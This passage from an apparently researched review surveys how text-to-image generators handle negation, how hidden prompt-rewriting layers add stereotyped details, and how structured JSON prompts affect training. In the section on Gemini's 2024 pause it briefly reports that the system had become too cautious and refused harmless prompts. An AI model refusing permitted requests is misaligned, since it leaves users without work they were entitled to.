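Excluding a colour also works badly. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of open generators on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Detection software checked that the object was present and had an acceptable colour. The generators succeeded 85.0% of the time when the prompt specified a colour but only 31.3% when it excluded one. In 41.5% of failed requirements across the whole benchmark, which also covers materials and spatial relations, the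 image showed exactly what the prompt had excluded.

The 31.3% is strikingly low, because a cup in a random one of the benchmark's ten colours would usually not be red. The word "red" probably made red cups more likely, although some of the excluded colours could also have been the ones the model uses by default. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that a control prompt without the colour would help to settle this, but they did not run one.

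Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, found even higher failure rates. People could still see the negated thing in 87% of the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image made from prompts with negations. The prompts covered attributes and relations as well as objects, including an "unlit" lamp and a road with no ambulance. By automatic scoring, the three open generators in the study did best when the prompt used an opposite instead of a negation, such as "dirty" instead of "not clean". This gives some support to Google's advice to describe the desired state.

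### Dropping a word or excluding it

Proprietary systems rewrite prompts internally, so their advantage on templated negation could come from the rewriter or the generator. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues gave the five open generators prompts rewritten by Qwen-Image's official rewriter and by Ideogram's Magic Prompt. Both rewriters lengthened the prompts from about 19 tokens to almost 120.

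Ideogram's rewriter removed 58% of the failures across negation, mental states and comparisons, and Qwen's removed 21%. The difference was greatest for negation, where the average failure rate over the five generators was 51% with the original prompts, 39% with Qwen's rewrites and 9% with Ideogram's. Qwen's rewriter lowered the failure rate for four of the generators but raised it from 64% to 81% for its own generator, Qwen-Image.

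The rewriters handled excluded objects differently. Given a prompt with "no book in sight", Ideogram's rewriter usually dropped the book and described the rest of the scene, as it did for 95% of the negation prompts. Qwen's rewriter stated the exclusion again in 98% of them, often as a separate clause. The researchers classified every rewrite in this way and compared the failure rates:

| Situation | Word dropped | Target explicitly excluded | Target only mentioned | Target described as visible |
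|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0% | 35% | 5% | – |
| Mental states | 4% | – | 71% | 82% |
| Comparisons | 4% | – | 33% | 75% |
| Hidden objects | 2% | 100% | 86% | 87% |

Each rewriter treated nearly all prompts containing negation the same way. There is therefore little concern that rewriters dropped words more often from easy prompts, which would exaggerate the benefit.

The more important limit is that dropping a word works only if the generator wouldn't have drawn the object anyway. "A bakery without bread" would become "a bakery", which is likely to have bread in it. The researchers left eight negation prompts out of this comparison because the unwanted object was a normal part of the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. Those prompts probably account for most of the 9% of failures that remained with Ideogram's rewriter.

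The prompt therefore shouldn't mention a basket if the generator rarely adds one to the bicycle. If it often does, a clause such as "the handlebars are bare" describes the desired result without the word "basket", though these studies did not test that kind of replacement directly.

When the open generators used Ideogram's rewriter, their failure rates on templated negation fell to between 7% and 11%, close to the 8% of Ideogram's own system. The rewriter could therefore account for the whole proprietary advantage, at least in Ideogram's case.

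Huang and colleagues also tested exclusions by adding the sentence "No [target] should appear in the image" to prompts about mental states and comparisons. With GPT-Image-1.5, the share of images containing the target fell from 89% to 14% for mental states and from 57% to 8% for comparisons. With the open generators, the share stayed about the same for mental states (86% and 85%) and rose from 54% to 66% for comparisons. The exclusion may have worked on GPT-Image-1.5 because its internal rewriter removed the target word before the generator received the prompt, but OpenAI does not reveal the rewritten text.

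### Attention to mentioned objects

An image generator gives each word in the prompt a weight, called attention, that controls how much each part of the image draws on that word. The researchers measured attention in FLUX.1-dev, SD3.5-Large and Qwen-Image. For comparison, they rewrote each prompt to request the target, for example by changing "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" to "The coach is standing next to a tiger".

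The target received 83% to 90% as much attention in the original prompts as in prompts that requested it. Cue words such as "no", "imagines", "like" and "hidden" received 60% to 76% as much attention as ordinary words. Failures were more common when the target received more attention and less common when the cue words did. In FLUX.1-dev, the failure rate was 44% when the target received the least attention and 77% when it received the most.

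This suggests why dropping the word works better. When a prompt contains "no book", the word "book" influences the image almost as strongly as if the prompt had requested one, while "no" has a relatively weak effect. Leaving out "book" removes its influence.

The text encoder retained the negation. Qwen-Image's encoder is also a language model, so the researchers asked it whether the target object would be visible in an image of each prompt. It correctly answered no for every negation prompt, yet Qwen-Image drew the excluded object in 64% of the images for those prompts.

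However, the measurements are correlations, and the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the images improved. One of their results also conflicts with the explanation, so attention is at best part of the cause. When Qwen's rewriter put an exclusion in its own clause, Qwen-Image gave the target only 58% as much attention as an average word, down from 82% in the original prompts, but its failure rate still rose.

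### Why rewriting fails for hidden objects

Neither rewriter helped with hidden objects. Qwen's raised the failure rates of all five generators to between 84% and 91%, and Ideogram's changed them by at most a few points. The rewriters rarely removed the hidden object from the prompt, and about half of the rewrites described it as visible. A toy in a closed box might become "visible through a gap in the lid".

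Hidden objects require more inference than negation. "No book" states the exclusion outright, but to leave the gingerbread men out of "a closed cookie jar contains gingerbread men", the rewriter has to infer that the jar is opaque. Qwen-Image's encoder also had trouble with this, correctly answering that the target would be out of sight for only 56% of these prompts. Across four encoders, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output for the target word was 53% to 62% accurate at telling whether a prompt hid or requested the target, where guessing would give 50%.

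In the few rewrites that dropped a hidden target, the failure rate was 2%. If a closed bag on a bicycle contains a laptop, the prompt can describe just the closed bag. This works only if someone recognises that the laptop doesn't need to be mentioned.

### Scores that reward the failure

Over-realization is hard to detect with common automatic scores. The researchers compared pairs of images from the same prompt and generator, one over-realized and one correct. CLIPScore rated the over-realized image higher in 64% of pairs. PickScore and HPSv2, which were trained on people's choices between images, did so in 66% and 65%.

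CLIPScore probably makes this mistake because a tiger in the picture matches the word "tiger", even if the prompt only used it in a comparison. Question-based scoring can have the same problem when its questions check that every mentioned object appears. VQAScore, a related method that asks a vision-language model whether the image shows the prompt, chose the correct image in 95% of negation pairs but the over-realized one in 75% of comparison pairs. Claude Opus 5, used as a general judge of how well the image matched the prompt, chose the correct image in 88% of all pairs.

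Developers who use the first three scores to select a rewriter or train a generator could therefore make over-realization worse. The wording of the evaluation questions also matters, because all eight vision-language judges tested by Elfatairy and colleagues agreed less with people when a question contained a negation. It is therefore safer to ask "Is the bench wooden?", with "no" as the correct answer, than "Is the bench non-wooden?"

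### High compliance with prohibitions

These failure rates seem inconsistent with the 94% compliance with prohibitions that Cazzaniga reported for Gemini 3 Pro Image. The difference between proprietary and open systems explains part of the gap. On templated negation, the three proprietary systems succeeded on 88% to 98% of images, similar to Cazzaniga's figure. Gautam and colleagues found that GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image responded to negation more than three times as strongly as open generators on the same prompts, although both still often failed. But Midjourney v7, also proprietary, did no better than the open generators.

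The proprietary advantage is only part of the explanation, because the same three systems succeeded on only 45% to 72% of the real negation prompts. None of them is the generator Cazzaniga used. The Nano Banana in the study is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google's *Nano Banana image generation* now lists as a legacy model, separate from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The newer generator may be better at leaving things out, but neither study compared the two.

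The prohibitions also differ. Many of Cazzaniga's concern technical defects, such as specular reflections (mirror-like highlights), that the generator might have avoided anyway.

Cazzaniga attributes the high compliance to guidance's ability to filter out unwanted content. This describes negative prompts, which some generators accept in a separate field. The sampler replaces the empty prompt in the guidance rule with the negative prompt, which pushes the image away from what that prompt describes. To exclude a basket, the user would enter "basket", not "no basket", so the generator does not have to interpret a negation. SCHEMA puts its prohibitions in the main prompt, where this mechanism would not apply unless the system moved them to a separate field.

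Cazzaniga's advice to turn requirements into prohibitions where possible is risky on other generators. The open generators that Elfatairy and colleagues tested handled colours far more reliably when the prompt stated what to draw rather than what to leave out.

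## Details added by the hidden rewriting step in commercial systems

In many commercial systems, a language model automatically rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. It may translate the prompt, resolve an ambiguity or add detail. If the prompt mentions a bag on a bicycle and the language model specifies brown leather, that hallucinated detail comes from the language model, not the generator. Someone who sees only the finished picture can't tell which model added it.

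### What users can see and switch off

The companies present rewriting as a way to get better images. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the documentation for its image tool, says the main language model automatically revises each prompt "for improved performance". In its example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, which was slightly unclear in the original. It also adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming, which the user didn't ask for.

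Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, which covers its Imagen generators, shows two rewrites of one request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. Both add a crisp white shirt, a bow tie, and a background filled with blue, yellow and green. If the example is typical, the rewriter has its own defaults, and running it twice adds only limited variety.

According to Ideogram's *Using Magic Prompt*, the company's rewriter adds more to simpler prompts. In one of Ideogram's examples, "A photo of a cat" becomes a ginger cat with green eyes, sitting on a vintage wooden chair by a sunlit window.

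Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, report that users typically can't turn the revision layer off. They also found that revised prompts appear in the programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software to a generator, but not on the web pages that most people use. The documentation shows some variation:

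| System | Off switch | Access to the revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image tool | None among the listed options | Programming interface |
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's cloud service | None | Programming interface |
| Imagen 4 | For developers | Programming interface, for prompts under 30 words |
| Ideogram | For all users, on by default | Programming interface |

Microsoft states that customers can neither disable nor customise prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3. By contrast, Ideogram's *Image Settings* advises people to turn off Magic Prompt, its rewriting feature, when they want the generator to follow their exact words.

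Structured rewriting can produce prompts that exceed Google's 30-word limit. The five bicycle clauses are much longer than that, so a developer who sent them to Imagen with the rewriter on would not have seen what it changed. Researchers can also lose access to revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to study xAI's system as well, but around March 2026 its API began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

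The companies give little reason for the missing switches beyond image quality. But according to a newer OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, developers can send a prompt straight to the image model instead of through a main language model. The prompt may still be rewritten if the image model has an internal rewriter, as Huang and colleagues suspected of GPT-Image-1.5.

### The same scenes in 31 settings

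Urman and colleagues built a benchmark, WORLDVIEW, to find out what revision layers add when a prompt names a place. It covers 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", in 14 areas of life, including housing, work, religion and policing. Each scene appears once in English with no place, and once in each of 31 combinations of language and place. For Italy, the prompt is the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Switzerland appears three times, in German, French and Italian. That makes 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

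The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the revised prompts along with the images. With GPT-Image-1.5, they could choose the language model that rewrote the prompts, and they used a small one, GPT-5.4 nano, to save money.

Some of the additions are easy to spot. DALL-E 3's revision layer added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground to "an opposition politician in Australia". It turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into someone running along the Nile with pyramids in the background. GPT-Image-1.5's layer added a street of snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif to a prompt for a lawyer in Finland.

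### Measuring distance from the default

The first of the study's two scores, markedness, compares the revised prompt for a scene in a named place with the revised prompt for the same scene without one. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

markedness = 1 − cos(*b*, *c*)

Here *b* is the vector for the version with no place and *c* is the vector for the version with a place. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If *b* = (1, 0) and *c* = (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the markedness is 0.2. If *c* were (0.6, 0.8), the markedness would be 0.4. A place's overall score is its average markedness across its prompts.

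When a prompt names no country, the revised version most resembles one about the United States, which had the lowest markedness on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom was next, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest markedness, up to 0.47 on DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African settings were nearly as high.

Urman and colleagues point out that a high score isn't a fault in itself, because a system should describe different places differently. Even a place that the language model treated exactly like the default would score above zero, because the model can rewrite the same prompt in many ways.

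Language could also account for some of the distance. The American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while most of the others were not. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 53% of its revised prompts in other languages, and the researchers translated those into English, which may have moved them further from the baseline. But DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned all their revised prompts in English, and the United States had the smallest distance with those models too.

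### Measuring a narrow vocabulary

The second score, flattening, is meant to show whether the revision layer adds the same few words to prompts about a place, whatever the topic. The researchers listed the words that the layer had added to each prompt and removed place names and common words. They then gave each remaining word a weight called TF-IDF, which is high when the layer often adds the word for one place and rarely for others. Two shares go into the score:

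- **Prevalence:** the share of different added words whose weight is above a cut-off, set so that a quarter of all weights on that system exceed it.
- **Spread:** the share of prompts to which the layer added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Suppose the layer adds 1,000 different words across the 280 prompts about Finland, and 180 of those words are above the cut-off. Prevalence is 180 ÷ 1,000 = 0.18. If 252 of the prompts contain at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow" or "birch", spread is 252 ÷ 280 = 0.90. The flattening score is (0.18 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.54.

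The highest real scores follow a similar pattern. Swedish prompts about Finland scored 0.55 on GPT-Image-1.5, and all three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 on every system. In these most flattened settings, prevalence was only 15% to 22%, but the ten most distinctive words, including "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", reached 77% to 96% of prompts. Even Finland prompts about advertising and politics gained winter scenery. On all three systems, the top ten words included "pyramid" for Egypt and "kurta", a long loose shirt, for India.

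Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, but the ordinary average they chose doesn't penalise an imbalance between the two, as they say it does. A geometric mean would, and it would lower the Finnish example from 0.54 to √(0.18 × 0.90) ≈ 0.40. The highest scores therefore mostly reflect spread. Spread is arguably the more useful number, since a high prevalence could also mean that the layer describes a place in a rich and specific way. For China, Ukraine and Romania, the layer added more distinctive words, but mostly to prompts where they were relevant.

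The results also don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western places, contrary to the paper's summary. Switzerland and Finland were flattened most, and the United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

The researchers themselves judged whether the words were stereotypes, by reading the 20 most distinctive words for each place. Many are hard to dispute as stereotypes, such as "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico. Others are probably leftovers from translation, such as "word", "see" and "locate" for China on GPT-Image-1.5.

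Snow might be justified in some of the scenes, since a user who writes "in Finland" may want the picture to look Finnish and snow is a quick way to achieve that. But this doesn't explain why nearly every topic gets the same scenery, and a user who can't see the revised prompt has no reason to ask for summer.

### Testing whether the revisions change the images

Words in a revised prompt matter only if they affect the picture, so the researchers had a vision-language model describe each image from the three systems, then found the words most distinctive of each place in those descriptions. On average, 33% to 46% of those words, depending on the system, were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. This overlap doesn't show that the revisions caused those details to appear, because a generator might have drawn pyramids for Egypt anyway.

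To test that, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revised versions to two open generators that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, keeping all settings the same. The test covered only the study's four English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India), because the language of a prompt can itself change the image. A vision-language model again described the images.

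The revised prompts made several national symbols much more common. The table shows the share of image descriptions that contained each word:

| Setting and word | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised | FLUX.2-dev, original | FLUX.2-dev, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 2% | 18% | 12% | 40% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 1% | 13% | 6% | 16% |
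| Australia, "desert" | 2% | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Australia, "arid" | 2% | 11% | 3% | 14% |

For each generator, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common and only one or two became less common. The paired images differed only in their prompts, so this is strong evidence that the revision layer added these details.

The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2-dev. One individual score is 1.29, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread here without dividing by two. These scores are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. Dividing by two would not change the relative increase, which is about 15% for both generators.

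The United Kingdom accounts for about half of that increase with SDXL Lightning and four fifths of it with FLUX.2-dev. For the United States, flattening rose by 7% with SDXL Lightning and 1% with FLUX.2-dev. Four settings are too few for a formal test of the averages, so the changes in individual words are better evidence.

India was a partial exception. Both generators already produced flattened images of India from the original prompts, with details such as bindis, dhotis and curry. The revision layer mostly added different ones, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (decorative floor patterns), and the flattening score rose by only 2% to 4%. Switching off the layer would therefore do little to make these generators' pictures of India less stereotyped.

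Markedness also rose for every setting with FLUX.2-dev and for every setting except India with SDXL Lightning. The largest rise with FLUX.2-dev was for the United States, from a median of 0.53 to 0.63. A rise in markedness alone is weak evidence of stereotyping, because American scenes also gained details, such as suburban streets, and a longer prompt may make any picture more specific.

### A Swiss case and other limits

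The causal test left out the most flattened places, none of which is English-speaking. Urman and colleagues therefore added a smaller test with Switzerland, using three versions of each prompt:

- the prompt in German, French or Italian, without revision
- the prompt in English with "in Switzerland" added, without revision
- GPT-Image-1.5's revision of that English prompt

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of language, and comparing the last two shows the effect of revision. Revision introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while changing the language introduced unrelated words such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This suggests that the revision layer adds stereotypes beyond English-speaking countries.

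The study also reports the distance between descriptions of the Swiss images and descriptions of images with no specified place, but these distances are harder to interpret. With SDXL Lightning, the median distance for the effect of revision was 0.78. Unrevised prompts about the United States gave a median of 0.60 with the same generator in the main test, so ordinary variation between pictures may account for a large part of the 0.78.

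All the revised prompts in both tests came from GPT-5.4 nano, and a larger language model might write less predictable ones. The image descriptions could also be biased. The researchers read 150 of them and found no invented cultural details, but they call this check informal. The benchmark is broad, but Cameroon is its only setting in sub-Saharan Africa, and it has none in Southeast Asia.

The companies have also been retiring the systems the study examined. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL-E 3, and OpenAI later set 1 December 2026 for GPT-Image-1.5. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Imagen. WORLDVIEW does not test their replacements, so its exact scores are best read as a record of how revision layers behaved up to spring 2026.

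### Hidden instructions that leave no revised prompt

Some generators use a language model without producing a readable new prompt. In Qwen-Image, for example, a language model processes the user's prompt and a fixed instruction, called the system prompt, then passes its internal representation directly to the image generator. Such system prompts typically include instructions to elaborate on details such as colour, quantity and spatial relations.

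Park and colleagues studied what these hidden instructions do by default. They ran 1,024 prompts on eight generators, four of which use a language model to process the prompt. Those four showed more demographic skew than the other four. This doesn't show that the language model caused the difference, because the generators also differ in their training and size.

Removing the system prompt, a more direct test, made little difference. The average skew, where 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.902 to 0.890 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 on SANA1.5. Gender skew rose slightly on SANA1.5. These figures do not support the paper's stronger claim that system prompts are an important source of demographic bias, at least for the default instructions of these two generators.

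The researchers also had the language model turn its internal representation back into text. Prompts that mentioned only an occupation often came back with gendered words, though less often when the system prompt was removed. The people described in the text matched those in the images 64% of the time. This suggests that some demographic details are present before image generation begins. But if the generator draws mostly men and the text mostly describes men, the two will often match by chance, so the 64% figure is hard to interpret on its own.

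The skew rose as the researchers made the prompts more detailed, first by adding a demographic attribute, then by adding an activity, and then by having a language model expand the prompt into a long description. The score excluded any attribute stated in the prompt, so the increase came from the unstated ones. For instance, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

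### Gemini's images of people in 2024

A system can also add variety where it doesn't belong. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, about three weeks after launching the feature, which was built on the generator Imagen 2. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, and some historical images were inaccurate. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

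Raghavan says users may well want a range of people when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog, and distinguishes these requests from ones for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or people in a particular historical setting. The first two requests leave ethnicity unstated, but the last two state or imply it, so varying it there is a misalignment.

Raghavan's statement mentions only "tuning", not prompt rewriting, so it can't show that a revision layer caused the errors. An example from WORLDVIEW shows how one could cause such errors. DALL-E 3's revision layer expanded "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Those details fit a prompt with no setting, but similar additions could contradict a prompt about a family in a medieval village.

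### The case for revision layers

Short prompts often give poorer images when the rewriting layer is turned off. DALL-E 3 was trained on long captions and rendered short prompts more accurately after they were expanded. Ideogram 4 was trained on structured captions, so Hugging Face's documentation recommends first expanding a short prompt into the same format. Google warned Imagen's users that without the rewriter, images might be of lower quality and match the prompt less well.

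The companies that sell these systems have an interest in presenting them well, but independent tests also found that rewriting helps with some tasks. When Park and colleagues rewrote user prompts to reduce stereotypes, the skew hardly changed, but the score for how well images matched the text rose from 0.277 to 0.293 on Qwen-Image and from 0.275 to 0.308 on SANA1.5. Ideogram's rewriter prevented most failures on prompts with instructions to leave something out. A rewriting step that translates prompts can also help people whose language the generator handles badly.

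Urman and colleagues did not measure whether the revised prompts improved the images in other ways, so we can't tell from their test whether users would be better off without the rewriting layer. That probably depends on the prompt. "A photo of a cat" specifies almost nothing, and many people will be happy with a ginger cat on a vintage chair. Expansion is less useful to someone who has written five clauses about a bicycle, and it does more harm if it changes one of them.

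## Prompts written as fields instead of prose

A language model that rewrites a prompt usually produces prose, but it can also fill in a form with separate fields for details such as an object's colour and position. The largest reported gains come from generators trained on captions in the same format. If the user's prompt doesn't specify a value for a field, the language model has to make one up.

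### Adding tuples to an ordinary prompt

The simplest version adds a few tuples, short ordered lists such as (bag, left of, wheel). In *Structured Information for Improving Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), researchers at KU Leuven appended tuples to ordinary prompts and gave the result to an unmodified Stable Diffusion XL. Some tuples described an object's colour and shape, and others described the relation between two objects.

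GPT-4o wrote the tuples for 500 training prompts, each describing two simple coloured shapes, such as a purple cube with a brown cube in front of it on the right. The researchers used the prompts and tuples to train T5-small, a language model with only 60 million parameters, to convert prompts into tuples by itself.

On 1,000 test prompts, a vision-language model answered questions such as "Is B on the right of A?" about each image. The spatial relation was right in 44.6% of images from plain prompts and 47.3% of images from prompts with tuples. Colour and shape improved by about 1.5 points each, which is within the variation between random seeds.

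The spatial improvement, which the paper calls substantial, amounts to fewer than three images in a hundred. The judge was a small model, and the correct answer to every question was yes, so a judge inclined to agree would have inflated both figures. The experiments also didn't include a prompt that repeated the relation in ordinary words, so the gain may come from stating the relation twice. Faulty conversion to tuples is probably not the problem, because tuples that people wrote did no better (45.3% against 45.7% on a set of 100 prompts).

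These tuples can reduce misalignment, but they contain only what the prompt already states. "A bicycle against a wall with a bag on it" would become something like (bag, on, bicycle), which still doesn't specify the bag's colour or size, or which side of the bicycle it is on.

### The viewer's left and the object's left

A tuple such as (bag, left of, wheel) is ambiguous, because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the object's own left. If a person in the picture faces the viewer, the person's left hand is on the right side of the image. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), a study of models that read images, includes a third possibility, the left of whoever the speaker is addressing.

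*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li et al., 2026) tests how generators handle the first two meanings. It uses 1,200 pairs of prompts, and each pair describes the same layout once from the viewer's position and once from that of an object with a clear front. An image was correct only if everything was in the right place and the objects faced the right way. The automatic evaluator was 87% accurate when compared with human judgments.

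Across 22 generators, an average of 26.5% of images were correct when the prompt described positions from the viewer's perspective, and 15.4% when it used the object's perspective. GPT-Image-2 fell from 68.2% to 38.2%. Seedream 5.0 had the highest score with the object's perspective, at 44.3%, but scored 64.1% with the viewer's. Many images failed because an object faced the wrong way, which happened about equally often with both wordings. The averages for placement alone were 55.1% with the viewer's perspective and 31.8% with the object's.

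The size of the gap depends on where the object's own left or right falls in the picture:

| Object's own left or right appears | Correct with viewer's wording | Correct with object's wording |
|---|---|---|
| On the same side of the image | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| In another direction, such as nearer or farther | 59.6% | 40.1% |
| On the opposite side of the image | 68.5% | 18.8% |

When the two meanings of "left" conflicted, generators put the object on the side the word names from the viewer's perspective in 74% of the images where the evaluator could find every object.

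The bicycle belongs in the middle row. When its front wheel points toward the right edge of the image, its right side faces the viewer. A generator has to work this out to follow "on the bicycle's right side", and generators often get it wrong. "On the side facing the viewer" avoids that step. The study supports the second wording, although hanging a bag on one side of a bicycle is a finer task than placing one object beside another.

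A language model can do the conversion before generation, with modest results. When Gu and colleagues used one to rewrite 120 of the object-centred prompts for three generators, average accuracy rose from 25.0% to 28.0%. On the hardest scenes, where placing one object depends on which way another faces, accuracy fell from 13.3% to 10.8%. The rewrite can use the wrong meaning of "left" or change which way an object faces. Checking each rewrite against its image raised the average to 29.2%, about four more correct images out of 360 than rewriting alone.

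### ByteDance's structured prompts

In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance use what they call structured prompts, which give positions as coordinates instead of words like "left". A language model, the prompter, turns the user's request into a record with named fields, and a generator trained on such records draws the image.

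The record is in JSON, a common text format that pairs each field's name with a value. It must include the overall intent, the scene and a list of elements, which are the objects and people in the picture. Each element has a short caption, a position and as many attributes or actions as it needs. Optional fields cover atmosphere, photography, style, lighting and relationships between elements. If the intent conflicts with a more specific field, the specific field takes precedence.

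A shortened record for the bicycle could look like this:

```json
{
  "ratio": "3:2",
  "intent": "A bicycle leans against a wall with a bag on its rear rack.",
  "scene": {
    "setting": "outdoors, daytime, overcast",
    "elements": [
      {"id": 3, "caption": "red brick wall",
       "position": [0, 0, 999, 880], "depth": 150}
    ]
  },
  "elements": [
    {"id": 1, "caption": "bicycle with a rear rack",
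     "position": [150, 270, 850, 900], "depth": 100,
     "color": "black frame",
     "orientation": "side view, front wheel toward the right edge"},
    {"id": 2, "caption": "canvas bag",
     "position": [200, 490, 330, 694], "depth": 90,
     "color": "dark green"}
  ],
  "relationships": [
    "The bag [200, 490, 330, 694] hangs from the rear rack of the bicycle [150, 270, 850, 900], on the side facing the viewer."
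  ],
  "style": "photorealistic",
  "lighting": "soft daylight"
}
```

The four numbers in each position are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a bounding box, on a scale from 0 to 999. The bag is 204 units tall, and the rear wheel of a bicycle this size would be about 408, so the record also sets the bag's height at about half the wheel's.

The relationship and the depth values specify which side of the bicycle the bag is on. The box alone does not, because a bag on the far side would occupy nearly the same box. Depth values run from 0 (nearest) to 255 (farthest). The labelled clauses people write by hand for Gemini had no label for where objects are relative to one another, but this format has several fields for it.

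The researchers produced records for the training images by combining a vision-language model with specialised models for body pose, depth and object outlines. A general model describes a scene well, but they found it less reliable at capturing exact geometry and telling a body's left side from its right.

### Measuring how much a caption says about its image

Chen and colleagues argue that a caption's length matters less than how much it reveals about the image. They measure this in two ways.

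Grounded Perplexity Gain (GPG) is the amount by which seeing the image makes the caption easier to predict. A vision-language model reads the caption one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It estimates the probability of each token twice, once with the image and once without:

GPG(y, I) = Σₜ mₜ · [log p(yₜ | I, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Here I is the image, y is the caption, and yₜ is the caption's t-th token. The factor mₜ is 1 for content tokens and 0 for the rest, such as brackets and field names.

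Suppose a caption says "the bag is dark green". If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.1 without the image and 0.9 with it, the word adds log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2. In "a bicycle has two wheels", the probability of "wheels" might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, which adds only about 0.05. A false detail lowers the total, because the image makes it less likely. True details that a reader wouldn't have guessed therefore add the most, while details that match the default, such as a banana being yellow, add little.

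Effective Detailness (ED) compares two lists of attributes. One model lists what it sees in the image, another lists what the caption states, and a third step matches them. Precision, P, is the share of the caption's attributes that the image supports. Recall, R, is the share of the image's attributes that the caption covers. The score combines them in a way that gives precision more weight:

ED = 1.25 · P · R ÷ (0.25 · P + R)

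A caption with P = 0.9 and R = 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with P = 0.5 and R = 0.9 scores 0.55. The second caption covers far more of the image, but half of its details are wrong. Chen and colleagues reason that a missing attribute only gives the generator less information, whereas an invented one trains it on false information.

### Fifteen training runs

The researchers then trained the same generator, BAGEL, 15 times, varying the captions but not the images, starting point or amount of training. Three runs used prose captions of increasing length. Six used structured prompts, beginning with a basic set of fields and adding one group at a time. The other six tested variations, such as removing a single field.

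The outcome was the training loss, the generator's average error as it learns to turn noise into the captioned image, so lower is better.

| Captions | GPG | ED | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prose | 106 | 0.759 | 0.4452 |
| Longest prose | 113 | 0.754 | 0.4454 |
| Basic fields | 112 | 0.749 | 0.4466 |
| + bounding boxes | 128 | 0.759 | 0.4438 |
| + scene context | 142 | 0.772 | 0.4428 |
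| + further attributes and actions | 165 | 0.793 | 0.4407 |
| + depth and relationships | 192 | 0.819 | 0.4384 |
| + photography of each element | 211 | 0.833 | 0.4370 |

Longer prose barely changed any of the three numbers, while each added group of fields improved all of them. Across the 15 runs, the relationship between GPG and loss was very close to linear (r = −0.984). That fit may be partly due to the researchers settling the details of both measures while working with these runs. They also trained each version only once.

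The experiment is weaker evidence against prose than it first appears because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it tested richer content and better organisation together. The longer prose captions described the same objects and relationships as the shorter ones in more words, so they unsurprisingly revealed little more about the image. The longer structured captions added new facts, such as where each object is. The format alone may even do nothing, since the basic fields in the table had about the same GPG as prose and a slightly higher loss.

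Removing only the scene description from the full record raised the loss by 0.0035, and removing only the bounding boxes raised it by 0.0014. Surprisingly, removing only the relationships raised it by less than 0.0001. Relationships may still be useful for a picture of a bicycle, because the loss is an average over whole images, and whether a bag hangs on the near or far side affects only a small part of the image.

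The lower loss carried over to the finished images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a full record for each request in a set, and the researchers removed fields to make simpler versions. They then gave each version to the BAGEL model trained on that kind of caption. The score on GenEval2, which tests whether images meet all the stated requirements, rose steadily from 46.8 with the basic fields to 57.7 with the full record.

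### The preference test and benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues also compared images directly, using 150 prompts. GPT-5.4 looked at two images from the same request and chose the one with fewer structural errors and a better match to the prompt. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The result is a net preference:

net preference = 100 × (wins − losses) ÷ 150

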